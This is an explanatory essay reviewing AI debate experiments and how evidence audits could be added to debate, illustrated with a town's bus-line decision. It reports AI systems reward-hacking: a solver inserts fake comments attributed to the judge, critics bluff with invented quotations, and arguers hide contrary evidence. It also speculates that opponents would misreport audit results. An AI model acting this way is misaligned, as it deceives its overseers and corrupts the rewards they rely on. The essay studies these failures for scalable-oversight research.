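In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built an evidence check into a debate. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. One argued for the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other argued for the most tempting wrong answer. After three rounds, the judge chose between the two answers. The debaters marked their quotations, and a program looked for the same words in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labelled each quotation verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

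The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer. The lone arguer defended the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A lone arguer | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the story, not who says them, whether that character is lying, or whether the words are relevant to the question. If a transport report says that nobody expects ridership to stay flat, a debater could quote "ridership to stay flat" and the program would accept it. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could also turn a question into a statement.

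Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debate judgments, the debater arguing for the correct answer had picked poor quotations, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. (A mistake could have several causes.) Arguers defending a wrong answer without an opponent often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided the ones that would refute it. When judges asked them for contrary evidence, they usually got none, so they couldn't tell whether the arguer was hiding a passage or no such passage existed.

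The clearest advantage of debate over checking the arguer's own claims is that an opponent that has read the story can quote the hidden passage, but this works only if such a passage exists. P4 is a forecast, so it is more like the answers that were hard to demonstrate with quotations.

In another test, AI judges did best when debaters could only use quotations, less well when they could both quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. Free argument helped the wrong side more than the right one. A developer who responded by allowing only checked evidence would prevent the opponent in the bus debate from objecting, because that objection is a piece of reasoning.

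Khan and colleagues also found no benefit from debate when the judge had the same information as the debaters, at least with the models of the time. The official deciding on line 7 is partly in this position, since anyone can look up the cost of the bus. But the official hasn't considered that ridership might change.

### Web sources the judge cannot open

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) let two copies of GPT-4o cite web pages while debating 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. For each claim, the researchers collected both accurate and misleading pages so that each side had something to cite. The judges read the arguments and could ask questions, but couldn't open the pages.

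The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of vaccines and masks. Over 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. Over 448 conversations with a single adviser, which argued for the wrong side about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference came mostly from people with mainstream views, who were 71.1% accurate after debates and 56.0% accurate after talking to the adviser. Sceptics were 69.0% and 64.3% accurate, a gap that could be due to chance.

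When a single adviser argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge's final answer was correct only 49% of the time.

The design probably makes debate look somewhat better than it is. The 68 participants talked to single advisers first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. But accuracy before the conversations was nearly the same in both conditions, so this selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

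The experiment suggests that an opponent can protect a judge from a misleading source that the judge can't inspect. But the true side had an advantage, because Rahman and colleagues found accurate pages easily and often had to search unreliable sites to find misleading ones. An opponent that questions a forecast about one town's taxis may not have that advantage.

### Training models to win debates

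*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the same kind of stories to study what models learn when they train to win. The researchers had a small Llama 3 model write two speeches for the same side, estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each, and trained the model towards the more convincing speech. They trained another copy in the same way to persuade the judge with no opponent present. The correct answers were not used to train either copy.

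After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The lone arguer became repetitive instead, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech came from its first. Judges became four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters but no more accurate with the trained lone arguers.

This is encouraging for audits, since an opponent seems to push a model towards evidence and away from repetition that can inflate a plain average. But a model that quotes more doesn't necessarily choose better quotations. In one transcript, a debater argues that a family is travelling to make money and quotes the grandfather boasting that he once made a hundred million dollars. The opponent replies that the quotation expresses a personal grievance and is not evidence about the trip.

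That reply is the kind of objection the bus debate needs, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that such replies influenced the judge. A judge who heard a lone arguer was right 68% of the time. Judging a lone arguer for each answer separately and averaging the judgments gave 72%. Showing the judge both sets of speeches together gave 75%, although neither arguer had seen the other's case. A full debate gave 77%, and single-round debates, in which neither arguer could reply to the other, did just as well. So most of the benefit came from hearing the evidence for both answers. In the bus debate, hearing the evidence for keeping the line might not be enough, because the flaw lies in a step that the arguer left out. But these were small models, and stronger ones may refute each other better.

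### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that an opponent can protect a judge during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acts as both solver and critic. The solver answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic reads the solution and writes a critique. Both can reason in private first.

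The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen throughout training. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times. If a share $r$ of its votes favours the solver, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{solver}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r$$

so six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure what was happening.

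They compared this with training the solver on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training it directly on the correct answers. On problems kept out of training, peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the correct answers. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the correct answers. The gain of about two points is small, and the comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four with one and one with the correct answers.

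After the peak, without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. The solver learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic, and was doing so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability as the correlation between its verdicts and the correct answers. Unlike plain accuracy, this correlation isn't high for a judge that approves nearly everything when most answers are correct. It fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. That stability would be valuable for questions like line 7, where developers have no correct answers and can't tell when to stop training.

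Some of the stability may come from slower learning. To keep training with two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A model that learns more slowly will also learn to fool the judge more slowly. Slower learning can't easily explain the higher peak, but it makes the long plateau harder to interpret.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the arguments themselves help. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was most reliable when the solver could reply to the critique, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

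Kenton and colleagues also asked the solver to write its solution in short numbered steps, without a critic, so that the judge could check one step at a time. This resembles claim decomposition. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and then fell faster. They suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics, so the result is only weak evidence about audits. But it shows that splitting an argument into easily checked pieces isn't enough by itself to protect a judge.

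### What the critics learned

The good results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with debaters fooling the judge unless developers restrict them.

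Khan and colleagues had already seen a similar bias. Their AI judge preferred longer arguments, even worse ones, so they limited debaters to 150 words per round.

The rewards also made the critic less honest. Under the standard instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it got no reward for conceding. It pointed out steps the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

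With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. An exact text match like the one in Khan and colleagues' debates would easily catch the invented quotations, since the program already has the solution, but it would not catch the false claims of misreading.

A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may still struggle to convince the judge. In another test, the researchers froze the solver and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although one trained only to label solutions learned to do that reasonably well. The opponent would therefore have to convince the judge about P4 as well as find it.

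Other researchers ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. They attribute this to the set-up. The other model had nearly mastered its easier mathematics problems before training began, so the other researchers held it back by restricting how long it could reason. This explanation is plausible but untested. The two results may also be more similar than they seem, since DeepMind's critic also dominated until the researchers limited its words.

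### Judges that stop checking

A good critic doesn't help if the judge handles the critique badly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training any of the models. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They tried five pairs of strong and weak models.

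Debate improved the judge's score (macro-F1) by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, compared with letting the solver defend its answer unopposed, and made no difference in the other two. Where debate helped, it was mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critique. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage and the judge tended to summarise what it had read. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were missing from the same pairs, and there were only five pairs in total, the results can't show which matters more.

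A second round of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the first critique agreed with those who saw a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (June 2026), added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

People may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on little-known technologies such as mirror life. They chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate,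 accuracy stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

These judges had two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Part of the rise may come from people who gave up a wrong belief without acquiring the right one. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy further, to 65.3%, but letting them discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved in accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models didn't change significantly when the researchers gave them no mistaken belief to start with. The title is a little unfair to the models, since GPT-5.2 was far more accurate before reading the debate than people were after it. The human result is probably more relevant to an official who knows little about transport, and it suggests that a debate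 would help but that the official could still easily be wrong.

### The bus argument as a debate

Suppose the arguer presents P1 to P3 and recommends taxis. The opponent writes: "At €11 a ride, the taxis cost more than the bus once residents take about 109,000 rides a year. The arguer assumes they will take 41,000, but a cheap taxi at the door may attract people who now walk."

That takes 39 words, so it would fit within the strictest limit Kenton and colleagues tried. Word limits may matter less for missing premises than for mathematical errors, because a person can often name an assumption in one sentence.

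The arguer could concede the objection and suggest a six-month trial or a cap on subsidised rides. It could cite a town where ridership stayed flat, and the opponent could then look for one where it doubled. Or it could answer that the opponent has offered no evidence that ridership will rise, while every figure in the case for taxis comes from the city's own records. That last reply is true, and a judge who likes evidence may find it convincing.

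The verdict depends a lot on what the judge has to decide. In DeepMind's experiment, the judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct, regardless of how good the reasoning was. A judge applying that standard to line 7 would have to predict whether the taxis will save money. If residents take 80,000 rides, the city saves €320,000, and an arguer that never mentioned ridership is right.

A better question would be whether the stated premises support the conclusion. The judge doesn't need to know next year's ridership to see that they don't, because 110,000 rides would wipe out the saving.

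Another difficulty is that an opponent rewarded with $1-r$ benefits from attacking every argument, even one that states P4 openly and gives the number of rides at which the saving disappears. If the judge takes off as many votes for a doubt the arguer has already raised as for one the arguer left out, the arguer gains nothing by being candid. The opponent could also raise remote doubts, such as the taxi firm going bankrupt. The judge would need to ignore these and any doubt the arguer has already dealt with.

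### Three places for an audit

Developers could add an audit to such a debate by showing the audit's score to the judge, by making the score part of the reward, or by giving the opponent the audit as a tool. No experiment has compared these options, so the following predictions come from calculation and from the studies above.

Showing the judge a score is the easiest option and probably the most misleading. In the bus debate, all three of the arguer's claims are supported. The opponent's two sentences contain roughly three claims, and an audit that accepts arithmetic would pass the one about 109,000 rides. A search would find nothing on the other two, which are about what the argument assumes and whether people who now walk will take taxis. The judge would see 100% for the arguer and 33% for the opponent, even though the opponent is right.

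Judges may well defer to such numbers. Of the human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% relied mostly on quotations, and AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. A model that stops checking a solution once a critic has commented on it might also stop once it sees a list of passed checks. The arguer would then have a good reason to pad its case with facts from the timetable. Showing the result for each claim, without a total, would help. For each failed claim, the judge should also see whether the evidence contradicted it or the search found nothing.

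If the audit is part of the reward, the arguer might earn

$$r + w f$$

where $f$ is the share of its claims that pass and $w$ is the weight of the audit. Leaving P4 out raises $f$ from 3/4 to 1, a gain of $w/4$. Each of the judge's eight votes is worth 1/8. The opponent's objection therefore has to cost the evasive arguer more than $2w$ votes, on average, compared with a candid one. With $w$ = 1 that is two votes out of eight, which an opponent may not always manage. With $w$ = 0.1 it is a fifth of a vote, so even an opponent that often missed the gap could deter the omission. An opponent thus makes a small audit bonus safer than it would be for a model trained alone.

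The bonus would do more harm if the opponent received it too. The opponent would get an audit share of 1/3 for naming P4, but 3/3 for writing three true sentences about the stops on line 7. The difference is worth more than five votes when $w$ = 1, and about half a vote when $w$ = 0.1. Training would push the opponent away from the one objection that the city needs to hear. Both debaters could also gain by padding, so the game would no longer be zero-sum. DeepMind's word limits wouldn't prevent this by themselves, because they applied to critiques and replies but not to the first solution, where an arguer could put most of its filler.

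Letting the opponent do the audit avoids much of this. The opponent chooses which claims to check and shows the judge what it found, so it can ignore the colour of the buses. It can also look for evidence on points the arguer never mentioned, such as what happened to demand in towns that made the same change.

An opponent that gets more reward when the arguer loses would run many checks and mention only the failures. It might also present "unsupported" as "false". Critics bluffed in DeepMind's experiment, which suggests that training would quickly produce such tricks if the judge were weak. A program should therefore send the results directly to the judge, with the query and the source, and list every check the opponent ran. The arguer should have the same checking tool for its reply.

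The opponent would still have to bring up ridership. DeepMind used one model for both roles, which saves memory, but the solver and the critic may then share blind spots. If the model overlooks ridership when it argues for taxis, it may also overlook it when it argues against them. A separate model could help, but developers would probably have to train it alongside the arguer. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, training with a critic that didn't learn worked no better than training without a critic.

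Researchers could compare the three uses by testing each on arguments with a known premise removed. They would count how often the opponent names the missing premise, and how often the judge changes its verdict as a result. They would also need to test complete arguments, to see how often the opponent wins by inventing a gap. Running both tests before and after training would show whether the debaters had become better at finding missing premises or only better at winning.
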